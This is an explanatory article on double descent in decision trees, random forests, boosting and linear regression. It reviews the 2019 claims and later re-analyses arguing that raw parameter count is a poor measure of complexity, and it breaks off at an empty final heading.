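# Double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression, and why parameter count is a poor measure of model complexity

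## What is double descent, and where was it reported outside neural networks?

Double descent is a pattern in which a predictive model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. Statistics textbooks describe only the first fall and the rise, which occurs because a model with too many adjustable numbers fits the noise in its data and predicts badly. The second fall has drawn the most attention in neural networks, which often have far more adjustable numbers than data points. But in 2019 four researchers also reported it for random forests, boosting and linear regression. In 2023 three others reran those experiments and concluded that the curves had a more ordinary explanation. Much of the disagreement is about which measure of model complexity to plot on the horizontal axis.

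### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A regression problem starts from n training examples. Each pairs an input x, a list of features such as the size and age of a house, with a label y, such as its price. A fitting procedure uses the examples to produce a function f that predicts y for any x, including houses outside the training examples. The standard penalty for a wrong prediction is squared loss, (y − f(x))². Training error is the average loss on the training examples, and test error is the average loss on fresh data from the same source. The fitting procedure can only work on training error, but the person using the model cares about test error, and low training error does not guarantee low test error.

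Statisticians split test error into parts. Suppose every label is a true value, f*(x), plus random noise with variance σ². Now imagine collecting a new training set many times over and refitting the model each time. At any one x the predictions will scatter. The bias is the gap between their average and f*(x), and the variance is the size of their scatter around that average. With squared loss the pieces add up exactly:

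expected test error = bias² + variance + σ²

No method can get rid of the last term, which is the noise in the new label itself.

Nearest-neighbour regression makes the other two terms easy to see. To predict at x, it averages the labels of the k training examples whose inputs are closest to x. The simplest model has k = n and predicts the mean of all the labels for every x. The most complex has k = 1 and copies the label of the closest example. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) covers this case. If the training inputs are fixed and only the noise varies, the variance is σ²/k. With σ = 5, the value in one of Curth's simulations, the variance is 25 at k = 1, 5 at k = 5 and 0.25 at k = 100. Unavoidable noise adds another 25, so the expected loss at k = 1 is 50 before any bias. Bias tends to grow with k, because a larger k brings in examples farther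 from x, whose true values differ more from the one at x. In the simulation, which had 100 training examples and five features, test error was U-shaped in k, with its lowest point at an intermediate value.

The bias falls as k shrinks if the test reuses the training inputs and only draws new labels for them, because each point is then its own nearest neighbour and the bias at k = 1 is exactly zero. At new inputs, the bias does not always fall. The nearest neighbour sits some distance away and has a somewhat different true value, so averaging a few neighbours on different sides can give a closer estimate. In Curth's simulation, the squared bias at new inputs was U-shaped, and bias and variance both fell as k rose from 1 to 10. Test error at new inputs remained U-shaped even with the noise set to zero. The U-shaped error curve in textbooks can therefore appear without the bias-variance trade-off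 they give as its cause.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces that trade-off back to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who called it an "uncertainty principle" in 1952. A 1990 textbook by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani included it, and in 1992 Stuart Geman and colleagues brought it to machine learning, writing that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Their experiments gave clean U-shaped curves for nearest neighbours and for kernel regression, a related averaging method. For neural networks, the variance dipped in the largest models, and they attributed this to trouble with the training. Neal objects that the sum above is an identity, which holds for any method and does not prevent bias and variance from shrinking at the same time.

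Part of the theory behind the U-shaped curve relies on counting parameters. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, the variance of the predictions at the training inputs averages pσ²/n, so each extra coefficient adds the same amount of variance. For many other models, mathematicians have proved upper limits on test error that grow with the number of parameters. As Neal points out, an upper limit cannot show that a large model actually does badly. Still, results like these made it natural to draw the U-shaped curve with the parameter count, the number of fitted values a model stores, on the horizontal axis.

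### Four methods and their parameters

What counts as a parameter depends on the method. A regression tree divides the data with a series of tests on single features, such as whether a house is smaller than 90 square metres, and each test sends an example left or right. Every example ends up in one of the final groups, called leaves, and the tree predicts the average training label of that leaf. Its parameters are these averages, one per leaf.

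A random forest averages the predictions of a collection of such trees, usually large ones. The trees differ because each split can use only a random selection of the features and, in the usual recipe, each tree is also trained on its own random resample of the data. The forest's raw parameter count is the total number of leaves in its trees. The ensemble size is the number of separately trained models in an average like this.

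Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but builds them one after another. Each new tree, usually a small one, is fitted to the residuals, the differences between the labels and the current predictions. The prediction after round t + 1 is f(t+1) = f(t) + εh(t), where h(t) is the new tree and ε, the learning rate, is the fraction of its output added to the previous prediction. Since each round fits the remaining errors, more rounds generally lower the training error.

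Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the training error. It has one coefficient per feature, so the only way to enlarge the model is to construct more features from the same inputs. One way to do this is with random Fourier features, which are cosine-type transformations of the inputs with randomly drawn frequencies. A researcher can generate any number of them. Once the features outnumber the training examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

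A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, and the interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that achieves this. For linear regression with a single output, the threshold normally lies at n features, where n is the number of training examples. A single tree needs at most n leaves, one per example, and often fewer, because neighbouring examples can share a label. An interpolating model has also fitted the noise in the data. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, therefore treats a perfect fit to the training data as a sign of overfitting and warns that such a model will usually predict badly on new data.

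### One curve for many kinds of model

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, 2019) coined the term "double descent" for a single curve meant to cover both textbook theory and modern practice. Textbooks warned that models with zero training error typically predict poorly on new data, but practitioners were already training neural networks to that point and getting accurate predictions, sometimes even with heavily corrupted labels. In the proposed curve, test error first follows the familiar U as model capacity grows, falling to a "sweet spot" and then rising. It is typically high near the interpolation threshold, where models first fit the training data exactly. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again and typically ends up lower than it was at the sweet spot.

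The horizontal axis of the double descent curve shows capacity, the richness of the set of functions that a method can choose from. Belkin and colleagues measured capacity by the number of parameters needed to specify one function in the set. This convention is harmless for linear regression with few features, but it can mislead in other cases.

All models past the threshold have zero training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues attributed the improvement to how the procedure picks one interpolating function out of many. A larger set contains more functions that pass through all the data, and some of these are smoother, or have a smaller norm, than any in the smaller set. A procedure that favors such functions therefore finds better ones as the set grows, provided the true function is itself fairly smooth. They compared this preference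 to Occam's razor. To illustrate it, they fitted ten data points using randomly drawn features with a single bend each. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother between the points.

Support for this explanation varies by method. In linear regression, the researcher explicitly imposes the preference for a small norm. The accompanying theorem bounds the error of an interpolating function by an expression that grows with the function's norm, but it covers only labels without noise. For neural networks, there was some evidence that common training algorithms have a similar preference, but this was still a conjecture. For forests, the argument was that a single fully grown tree gives a jagged function, and averaging many trees gives a smoother one.

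The breadth of the claim was a large part of its appeal. Besides neural networks with one hidden layer, Belkin and colleagues reported the curve in linear regression on random Fourier features, random forests, and L2-boosting (boosting with squared loss). They filed the regression experiment under neural networks because the model can be viewed as a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, but only the last layer's coefficients are fitted, so it is in substance linear regression. If methods this different all produce the same curve, it is natural to infer that the curve belongs to statistical learning in general and has little to do with the peculiarities of neural networks.

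### Sightings before 2019

Belkin and colleagues also suggested why the second descent might have gone unnoticed. Classical work on linear models usually assumed a small, fixed set of features. Statisticians who used richer families of functions almost always added regularisation, a penalty or constraint that limits how closely a model fits the training data, and this can flatten the peak or prevent interpolation. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few model sizes can miss it.

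*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published the 2019 paper, pointed out that some researchers had noticed double descent earlier. F. Vallet and colleagues found the peak by experiment in 1989, using artificial data and classifiers trained by minimum-norm linear regression. They varied the number of training examples n and held the number of features N fixed, so the peak appeared as a range where more data made the predictions worse. Physicists who took up the problem often plotted error against the ratio n/N. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings and in the limit of very large N, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as n/N moves away from 1, where the peak occurs. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves on real data in which the number of features varied, and these look much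 like the ones from 2019.

The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* warns against confusing the curve of error against sample size with the curve of error against number of features, although the same instability can produce a peak in both. The early work also found methods with no peak. Duin saw none for the linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The 2019 work was still new, as Loog and colleagues acknowledged, because it covered two-layer neural networks and random forests, while the earlier results concerned minimum-norm regression.

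### The dispute over the three curves

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the double descent results for forests, boosting and linear regression. They reproduced the peaks but objected to combining two kinds of growth on one axis. In each experiment, they argue, the parameter count grows first in one way and then in another, and the second descent begins exactly at the switch. When only one kind of growth is varied, they found, test error follows either a U-shaped curve or an L-shaped one that drops and levels off. For forests and boosting, the switch is a visible choice by the experimenter. It is much harder to spot in linear regression, because the parameter count appears to be the number of features throughout.

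Whether boosting shows double descent along a single axis is still an open question. Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, accepts that the 2019 boosting curve joined two mechanisms, but reports a peak when only the number of thresholds the tree-building program may consider for splitting the data varies.

Curth and colleagues conclude that the 2019 curves for trees, boosting and linear regression do not contradict the U-shaped relation between complexity and test error, because the raw parameter count on the horizontal axis was a poor measure of complexity. They deliberately left out neural networks, so their argument does not settle whether double descent has a similar origin there.

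## Does test error fall twice in decision trees and random forests?

Trees and forests are the easiest of the three cases to analyze, because the switch from growing one tree to adding more trees is clearly visible. Belkin and colleagues trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, each made up of 784 pixel values. They turned every label into ten numbers, a one for the correct digit and zeros for the other nine, and fitted these with squared loss. They first allowed a single tree more and more leaves until it fit the training data exactly, and test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. They then kept the trees at full size and averaged the predictions of more and more of them, and test error fell a second time.

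The trees in this average differ only because each split could choose from a random subset of the pixels. Belkin and colleagues switched off the bootstrap, the random resampling of training examples that forests normally use, so that every tree saw all the images and could fit them all. On regression problems they ran the experiment with and without the bootstrap. With it, a single tree no longer fitted all the data, and they needed several trees to reach interpolation, but the curves looked much the same. They acknowledged that the axis changes halfway along, describing the capacity on it as "defined in this hybrid fashion".

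### Why a tree runs out of leaves

Anyone who wanted to plot more parameters than data points had to make this change. Since neither side of a split can be empty, a tree has at most one leaf per training example, and most trees stop well short of that. For example, a tree that only has to decide whether an image shows a 7 can put hundreds of similar non-7s into one leaf. Raising the leaf limit from 10,000 to 50,000 therefore changes nothing.

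Adding a second tree of the same size doubles the raw parameter count, and a hundredth tree adds as many leaf values as the second did. It is doubtful that these should count as the same kind of parameter as leaves added to a single tree. Averaging 100 identical copies of one tree multiplies the raw count by 100 but changes no predictions. If extra trees lower the test error, they do so because they differ from one another, and the parameter count does not measure how much they differ.

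### Leaves and trees on separate axes

Curth and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same number of images, the same random choice of pixels at each split and no bootstrap, and obtained the same double descent curve. When they varied only the number of leaves in each tree, test error was U-shaped or L-shaped, and when they varied only the number of trees, it was L-shaped. The 2019 curve joins two of these curves end to end, first for a single tree of growing size and then for a growing number of full-size trees.

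If the peak in test error comes from the switch between adding leaves and adding trees, moving the switch should move the peak. Curth and colleagues started adding trees at several smaller leaf counts, and the peak moved with the switch. When they switched early enough, the peak disappeared, because the single tree's test error had not yet begun to rise. Some of these models had trees too small to ever reach zero training error, but their test error still showed a second descent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpolation triggers the second descent. In the original experiment, the second descent starts at interpolation because a tree that fits all the training data has no more leaves to add, so the experimenters had to start adding trees at that point.

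Curth and colleagues found the same shapes on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), and also when they measured the share of misclassified images instead of squared loss. All three datasets are image collections with ten classes, which is narrow evidence for a general claim about trees. But the argument about the join depends little on the data, and the L-shape in the number of trees follows from a short calculation.

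### The variance of an average

Suppose that the prediction of one randomly built tree at some input x has variance s², counting both the luck of the training sample and the luck of the random splits. Suppose also that any two trees in the forest have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum of B such predictions contains B terms of size s², one for each tree, and B(B − 1) terms of size ρs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

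variance of the forest = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B

As trees are added, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. Once the training data are fixed, the trees are independent draws from the same random procedure, so their correlation comes entirely from the shared training sample. Adding trees therefore averages out the randomness in tree-building but not the randomness in the training sample. Considering a random subset of features at each split helps because it lowers ρ, although it makes individual trees somewhat worse. The bias does not change with B, because the average of B trees has the same expected prediction as any one of them.

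Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this produces double descent. It uses ρ = 0.25 throughout and assumes that larger trees have less bias and more variance. The last four columns give squared bias plus variance for forests of different sizes. They leave out the noise in the new labels, which would add the same amount to every entry.

| Leaves per tree | Squared bias | Variance of one tree | 1 tree | 2 trees | 10 trees | 100 trees |
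|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 4.33 | 4.26 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 2.65 | 2.52 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.50 | 4.25 | 2.45 | 2.05 |

With one tree, test error is U-shaped as leaves are added: 5, 4, 6.5. In every row, error falls and then flattens as trees are added. Adding leaves to one tree until the bottom row, and then adding trees, gives errors of 5, 4, 6.5, 4.25, 2.45 and 2.05, which is a double descent. Adding trees from 100 leaves onward instead gives 5, 4, 3.25, 2.65 and 2.52, with no peak. With 100 trees, error only falls as leaves are added, because averaging has removed most of the variance that made large single trees bad. Neither interpolation nor the number of training examples appears in the table.

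The table also shows why the second descent looks so abrupt. Averaging two trees halves the removable part of the variance, and averaging ten removes 90% of it. A fully grown tree has the most variance to remove, so test error drops most steeply when the switch from growing one tree to adding more trees happens at that point.

Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees in random forest?*, proved that the expected squared error cannot fall and then rise as trees are added, but the share of misclassified examples can. If each tree has a 0.4 probability of classifying a test example correctly, one tree is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three trees about 35% of the time and a vote of 101 trees about 2% of the time. Voting improves accuracy on examples that most trees get right, usually faster than it reduces accuracy on the others, so the overall error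 rate can fall before it slowly rises. Probst and Boulesteix looked for this pattern in 306 public datasets and still recommended using as many trees as the computer can handle. This kind of rise comes from majority voting and is unrelated to the peak in the 2019 curve.

### Does another tree add capacity?

*To Bag is to Prune* (Goulet Coulombe, 2020) objected to the forest curve well before the 2023 re-analysis, calling it an artifact of an odd notion of capacity. Each tree in a forest fits the training labels from scratch, rather than jointly with the other trees as in boosting, so averaging trees that individually fail to interpolate will not give the forest a perfect fit. Goulet Coulombe therefore regards extra trees as a form of regularisation that stabilises the average, much as more coin tosses stabilise the proportion of heads. When plotted against tree depth, a forest's test error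 should fall steadily and only once.

Belkin and colleagues can correctly reply that averaging two trees enlarges the set of available functions, because the average can represent functions that no single tree of the same size can. But the fitting procedure picks each tree from the original set and averages the two, rather than searching the larger set for the function that best fits the data.

Goulet Coulombe also offers an explanation for why deep trees do so little harm in a forest. A tree grows from the top down and never revises a split, so later splits preserve the structure found by earlier ones. Suppose a branch has reached a group of N training examples whose labels differ only by noise. The best prediction for the group is its average label, but a fully grown tree keeps splitting and gives a new input the label of a single training example. If the splits are random enough, each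 tree's prediction is a random draw from the N labels, and the average over many trees approaches the group's average label. The forest therefore predicts new inputs as if each tree had stopped splitting at the right point.

Real forests only approximate this perfect randomness, and Goulet Coulombe tested how closely, using data simulated from five formulas with 400 training examples each. The benchmark was a set of trees trained on entirely separate samples. Single trees got worse once they grew past a certain depth. Forests that used both the bootstrap and random feature selection did not, and their accuracy ran parallel to the benchmark's as depth increased. Kanoh likewise found that a control forest improved steadily as its trees had more thresholds to choose from.

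A more formal version of the capacity argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Give each of the n training inputs a random label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. For each function h in the set, multiply its output at every input by the random label and average the products. Then take the largest average that any function in the set achieves, and repeat over many rounds of coin tosses:

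Rademacher complexity = expected value of max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

A set containing one function has a Rademacher complexity of zero, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses, on average, as often as it disagrees. A set that can reproduce every pattern of +1 and −1, such as the set of trees with a leaf for every example, has a complexity of one. If several functions from a set are averaged, the average's correlation with the coin tosses is the average of their correlations, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Adding all possible averages to the set therefore leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, however many trees go into each average.

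Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, built their case on this property. They cite a theorem that limits the test error of a weighted average of classifiers. The limit depends on how confidently the combined classifier classifies the training data and on the weighted average of the individual classifiers' complexities. Since the weights sum to one, adding trees of the same size to a forest doesn't change the average complexity. They concluded that the axis should show the average number of nodes (splits and leaves) per tree, not the total. On the 2019 curve, this average stops growing exactly where the second descent begins.

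Their experiments used five tabular datasets with between about 15,000 and 45,000 examples, on subjects such as income and bank marketing. They compared single trees with forests of 256 trees and increased the maximum number of leaves from 2 to 16,384. Single trees had a U-shaped test error curve on four datasets. On the fifth, EEG, their error only fell, but it stayed far above the forest's. The forests showed a single descent on every dataset except Adult, where the error rose slightly at the end. So a forest can overfit a little when its trees grow, which is consistent with the 2023 re-analysis, but none of these curves fell a second time.

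Nobody has an exact formula for the complexity of a tree, so Buschjäger and Morik used the estimate √(2m log(m + d)/n), where m is the number of nodes, d the number of features and n the number of training examples. On four of the five datasets, the forest had a higher estimated complexity than the single tree, because splits on randomly chosen features are less effective and a tree needs more of them. The forests still predicted better, so a higher estimate did not mean worse predictions. The estimate is also very loose for large trees. With 10,000 nodes, 10,000 training examples and 784 features, it exceeds 4, while the true complexity of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

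Buschjäger and Morik trained an overfitted tree, used it to label ten slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, and trained a forest on the result. This forest had the largest estimated complexity of all their models, yet its test error fell steadily. A single tree trained in the same way on labels from a good forest had a low complexity and overfitted badly. In their view, the training procedure explains more than the size of the model does. The theorem is therefore good evidence that extra trees do not add capacity in one precise sense, but it does little to show which of two models will predict better.

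A final experiment in the same study relates to the variance formula. The leaf values of a trained forest were adjusted to make the trees agree more or less with one another. The forest's error hardly changed over a wide range, because trees that disagreed more were also individually less accurate. The error rose only when the trees agreed so much that the forest behaved like a single tree, or disagreed so much that most of them were wrong.

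### A replication on tuberculosis genomes

The 2023 experiments used images, for which few people would choose trees. In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) repeated the design on a medical problem, using the genomes of tuberculosis bacteria to predict whether they resist the drug isoniazid. Comesaña Cimadevila selected 500 bacterial samples (isolates), half resistant and half susceptible, from an international collection of 12,289, then coded the labels as 1 and 0 and measured squared loss on test data.

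The test error of a single tree followed a clear U shape, from 0.137 at 2 leaves to 0.107 at 20 and 0.194 at 500. With 100 leaves per tree, error fell from 0.136 for one tree to 0.097 for 50. When leaves were added to one tree up to a limit and then more trees were added, error fell, rose and fell again for all four limits tried. The boosting experiments followed the same plan, with rounds in place of leaves. The error of a single boosted model was 0.123 after 10 rounds and 0.134 after 200. Averaging independently trained models of 50 rounds each lowered error from 0.108 for one model to 0.042 for 20. These results agree with those of Curth and colleagues.

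The study is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, partly because of how it arranges the data. Each place where an isolate's genome differs from the reference genome became a separate row with four features: its position, its type, and two measures of how reliably the laboratory had read it. The 500 isolates produced 765,413 rows, about 1,530 each. Comesaña Cimadevila reports a 70:30 split between training and test data but does not state whether all the rows from one isolate stay in the same set. If they do not, a tree can learn to recognise an isolate, for instance by its typical reading depth, and recall its label from the training data, so the test error would be a poor measure of performance on new patients. If they do, the study has in effect about 350 independent training examples, not half a million.

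Neither a split by rows nor a split by isolates fits all the numbers easily. A split by rows would leave about 536,000 rows for training, or over 1,000 for each leaf of a 500-leaf tree. Averages over so many rows vary little, so the steep rise in test error between 20 and 500 leaves would be surprising, and such a tree would be far from interpolating the training data. A split by isolates could produce the rise. But predicting 0.5 for every row gives an error of about 0.25, and it is not obvious how a single threshold on one of these four features could cut that to 0.137, when most differences in a genome have nothing to do with isoniazid.

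Some figures in the text also contradict each other. A single boosted model with 200 rounds has an error of 0.134 where Comesaña Cimadevila varies only the rounds, but 0.081 where the rounds form the first half of the composite axis. A single tree with 500 leaves has an error of 0.194 in one place and 0.145 in the other. The boosting curve on the composite axis supposedly reaches its minimum at 200 rounds, the largest number in the design, and then rises. After that point only the number of averaged models grows, and increasing that number alone supposedly never raises the error.

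The study includes a check on 500 artificial examples, generated from a known formula plus noise with a variance of 1. The expected test error therefore cannot be lower than 1, but the reported errors lie between 0.048 and 0.147. The study may have rescaled the labels without reporting it. The shapes of the curves may well be right, since the variance formula predicts them, but the study adds little independent confirmation until someone reruns the published code with the isolates kept apart.

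### Forests that fit the training data exactly

Much of the 2019 claim still holds. Without the bootstrap, every full-size tree gives the correct label at every training input, and so does their average. Despite textbook warnings about models that fit the training data perfectly, Belkin and colleagues found that this forest predicted better than any individual interpolating tree, which they attributed to the smoothing effect of averaging. Their critics do not dispute that explanation, but they do dispute that averaging makes the model more complex.

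One explanation of how a forest can fit noise and still predict well is that its predictions are "spiked-smooth". *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) connects this explanation with an older view of trees as a kind of nearest-neighbour method. Suppose that one training image has the wrong label. Every tree predicts the wrong label for that exact image. A slightly different image may land in the same leaf as the mislabelled one in some trees, but in most trees it lands with other training images, whose labels outvote the wrong one. The forest's prediction therefore has a narrow spike at the mislabelled image and is smooth around it, whereas a single tree predicts the wrong label across the whole leaf. Because a new input has different neighbours in different trees, a forest also spreads its weight over more training examples there than a single tree does, which lowers its number of effective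 parameters at that input.

Some forests can fit their training data exactly and still be consistent, meaning that their predictions approach the best possible ones as the training set grows. In *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) proved that several simplified forests that place their splits without looking at the data cannot do both. They proved that a forest that splits each group at its median can, and that the averaging created by random feature choice is enough to make it consistent. Standard forests are harder to analyse, but in simulations they were consistent while fitting the training data exactly, provided the bootstrap was off. Arnould and colleagues also bounded the size of the region in which the forest is tied to individual training labels, and showed that it shrinks to zero quickly as data accumulate.

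## Why does linear regression predict worst when features equal observations?

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues computed random Fourier features, which are waves in random combinations of the pixels, from 10,000 MNIST images. They used least squares to predict the ten numbers that encode each image's label, and varied only the number of features. Test error fell, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model first fitted all the training images exactly. At that size it could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, which researchers can compute directly with a kernel machine, a method that replaces the list of features with a similarity score for every pair of images.

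Test error peaks where the number of features equals the number of images, 10,000. Curth and colleagues argue that features beyond that number change the basis of the fit without adding fitted coefficients, but they do not dispute that the peak exists. The peak has little to do with images or waves, and it appears even in a regression on two data points.

### Least squares on either side of n

Write the training inputs as a table X with n rows, one per observation, and p columns, one per feature. The labels form a column y, and a list of coefficients b gives the predictions Xb. With fewer features than observations, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no b fits every label. Least squares then picks the b with the smallest sum of squared errors:

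b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy for p < n

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. At p = n exactly one b fits all the labels, provided that no row is a combination of the others. With more features than observations, the minimum-norm solution takes over:

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y for p > n

One reason to choose the minimum-norm solution is that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, finds it when started from zero with small enough steps. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients a little in the direction that lowers training error. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of this result. Because b starts at zero and each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, b always remains such a sum, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form.

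Suppose that a label is the sum of two features plus noise, and that the two training inputs are nearly identical, (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The true values are 2 and 2.1. If noise adds 0.2 to the second label, the coefficients must satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 2 and b₁ + 1.1b₂ = 2.3. Subtracting the equations gives 0.1b₂ = 0.3, so b₂ = 3 and b₁ = −1, although both true coefficients are 1. For a new input (1, 0), the model predicts −1 instead of 1. The prediction error is 2 because solving the equations divides the label error of 0.2 by the gap of 0.1 between the two inputs.

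Suppose we add a third feature that is unrelated to the labels and takes the values 1 and −1 in the two examples. The minimum-norm coefficients become about 1.02, 1.08 and −0.10. The examples differ a lot in the new feature, so a small coefficient on it can account for most of the noise, and the other two coefficients can stay near their true values. The prediction for a new input (1, 0, 0) is 1.02, and the sum of squared coefficients drops from 10 to about 2.2. A third training example with a clearly different input would also have helped, which is why the error is large only near p = n.

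### Dividing by small singular values

The general version of this example uses singular values. A direction is a weighted combination of the features whose squared weights sum to one. Every table X has perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on for which the columns of training values Xv₁, Xv₂ and so on are also perpendicular. The singular value γᵣ is the length of the column Xvᵣ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The training inputs vary a lot along a direction with a large singular value and barely vary along one with a tiny singular value. In the example with two features, the singular values are about 2.05 and 0.05. Adding the third feature raises the smaller one to 1.41.

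Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use these directions to split up the prediction error at a new input x. Let e be the list of residuals that the best possible linear rule on the same features would leave in the training labels, and let uᵣ be the column Xvᵣ divided by its length. For p < n, the gap between the fitted prediction and that of the best linear rule is

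Σᵣ (1/γᵣ) × (x · vᵣ) × (uᵣ · e)

Each singular direction of the training inputs adds to the prediction error a product of three factors: the reciprocal of its singular value, how far the new input extends along it, and how closely the residuals happen to line up with it. The error becomes very large when the training inputs barely vary along a direction, the residuals line up with it and the new input extends far along it. With more features than observations (p > n), the error contains the same sum plus a term for lost signal, because the training inputs span only n of the p directions and the minimum-norm solution has no component along the rest.

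The smallest singular value is lowest at p = n. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves this for any table of data. Adding a column never raises the smallest singular value while there are fewer features than observations, and never lowers it once there are at least as many. For independent standard normal features, random matrix theory puts the smallest singular value at roughly the difference between √n and √p. With 100 observations, it is about 2.9 at 50 features and 4.1 at 200 features, but only around 0.1 at 100 features. The variance a direction adds to the predictions grows with the reciprocal of its squared singular value, so the worst direction at 100 features can add hundreds of times as much variance as the worst direction at 50.

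Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data on life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes, keeping the features fixed and varying the number of observations. In all three datasets, test error spiked where the number of observations equaled the number of features, and the smallest singular value was lowest at the same point. They then removed one factor at a time, for instance by discarding all singular values below a cutoff, and the spike disappeared each time.

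The residuals e can include any part of the label that a linear rule on the chosen features cannot express, and this part has the same effect as random noise. This is presumably why the 2019 curve has such a tall peak even though nobody corrupted the MNIST labels. A linear rule on a few thousand random waves leaves some of the pattern unexplained, and near 10,000 features the fit divides that remainder by very small numbers.

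### An exact curve

For a simple enough model, the whole curve has a formula. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, assume D independent features with a standard normal distribution. The label is a weighted sum of all D features plus normal noise with variance σ². The analyst uses only p of the features and fits them to n observations, by least squares or with the minimum-norm solution. Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients on the p features in the model, and let U be the same sum for the features left out, plus σ². U is the variance that the model cannot explain. The expected test error is

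U × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2

S × (1 − n/p) + U × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

and infinite for the three values of p in between.

In both lines, U alone is the error that would remain if the analyst knew the true coefficients of the p features. The fraction next to the 1 accounts for the extra error from fitting U as though it were signal. The term S × (1 − n/p) is the lost signal. When p > n, the minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true coefficients that lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. For normally distributed features, this space points in a random direction, so it captures on average a fraction n/p of the coefficients' squared length.

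For p > n, the extra error is U times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is one divided by a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, with average 1/(p − n − 1), so the n entries together give the factor n/(p − n − 1). If there are only one or two squared variables, their sum is close to zero so often that the average of its reciprocal is infinite. Any single dataset still gives a finite error near p = n, but a few datasets with very large errors dominate the average over many datasets.

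Take n = 100 observations, D = 1,000 features with equal coefficients whose squares sum to 25, and noise variance 1.

| Features used | Unexplained variance U | Multiplier on U | Lost signal | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 26.0 |
| 50 | 24.75 | 2.02 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 23.75 | 11.00 | 0 | 261 |
| 98 | 23.55 | 99.00 | 0 | 2,331 |
| 99 to 101 | about 23.5 | infinite | at most 0.03 | infinite |
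| 110 | 23.25 | 12.11 | 0.25 | 282 |
| 200 | 21.00 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 44.7 |
| 500 | 13.50 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 22.50 | 23.6 |

The error peaks, but there is no first descent. The first feature explains 0.025 of the variance and adds about 0.27 in estimation error, so the error rises from the start and the best small model has no features. After the peak, a model needs more than 570 features to do better than that empty model. The best model uses all 1,000 features but recovers only about a tenth of the signal, and its error is 23.6, compared with 26 for predicting zero every time. Nearly all of its error is lost signal, whereas the error at the peak is almost entirely U multiplied by a large number. Label noise contributes little to the peak. With σ² = 0, the error at 98 features would still be 2,232, because the 902 features left out act as noise.

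Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that the largest model has the lowest error whenever the signal-to-noise ratio, the sum of squared coefficients divided by σ², exceeds D/(D − n − 1). In this example the ratio is 25 and the threshold is 1.11. If the squared coefficients summed to 1, the model with no features would have the lowest error, 2.00 against 2.01 for the largest model.

The result also depends on the analyst choosing features at random. Another of their examples has 40 observations, 100 features, coefficients whose squares sum to 1 and noise variance 0.04. Using all the features gives a test error of 0.67, and no smaller model does better when features are added in random order. But if the squared coefficients shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the analyst knows their order and adds the most important features first, the formula gives a minimum test error of about 0.12 at 14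 features. The error in the second descent never gets close to that. Belkin, Hsu and Xu present the random order as representing machine learning problems in which many features are useful but each is weak.

Their other model is closer to the 2019 experiment. It uses a random selection of waves to describe a function on a circle, but has no label noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) adds label noise and gives exact formulas for finite samples and the large-sample limit.

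### When the second descent goes lower than the first

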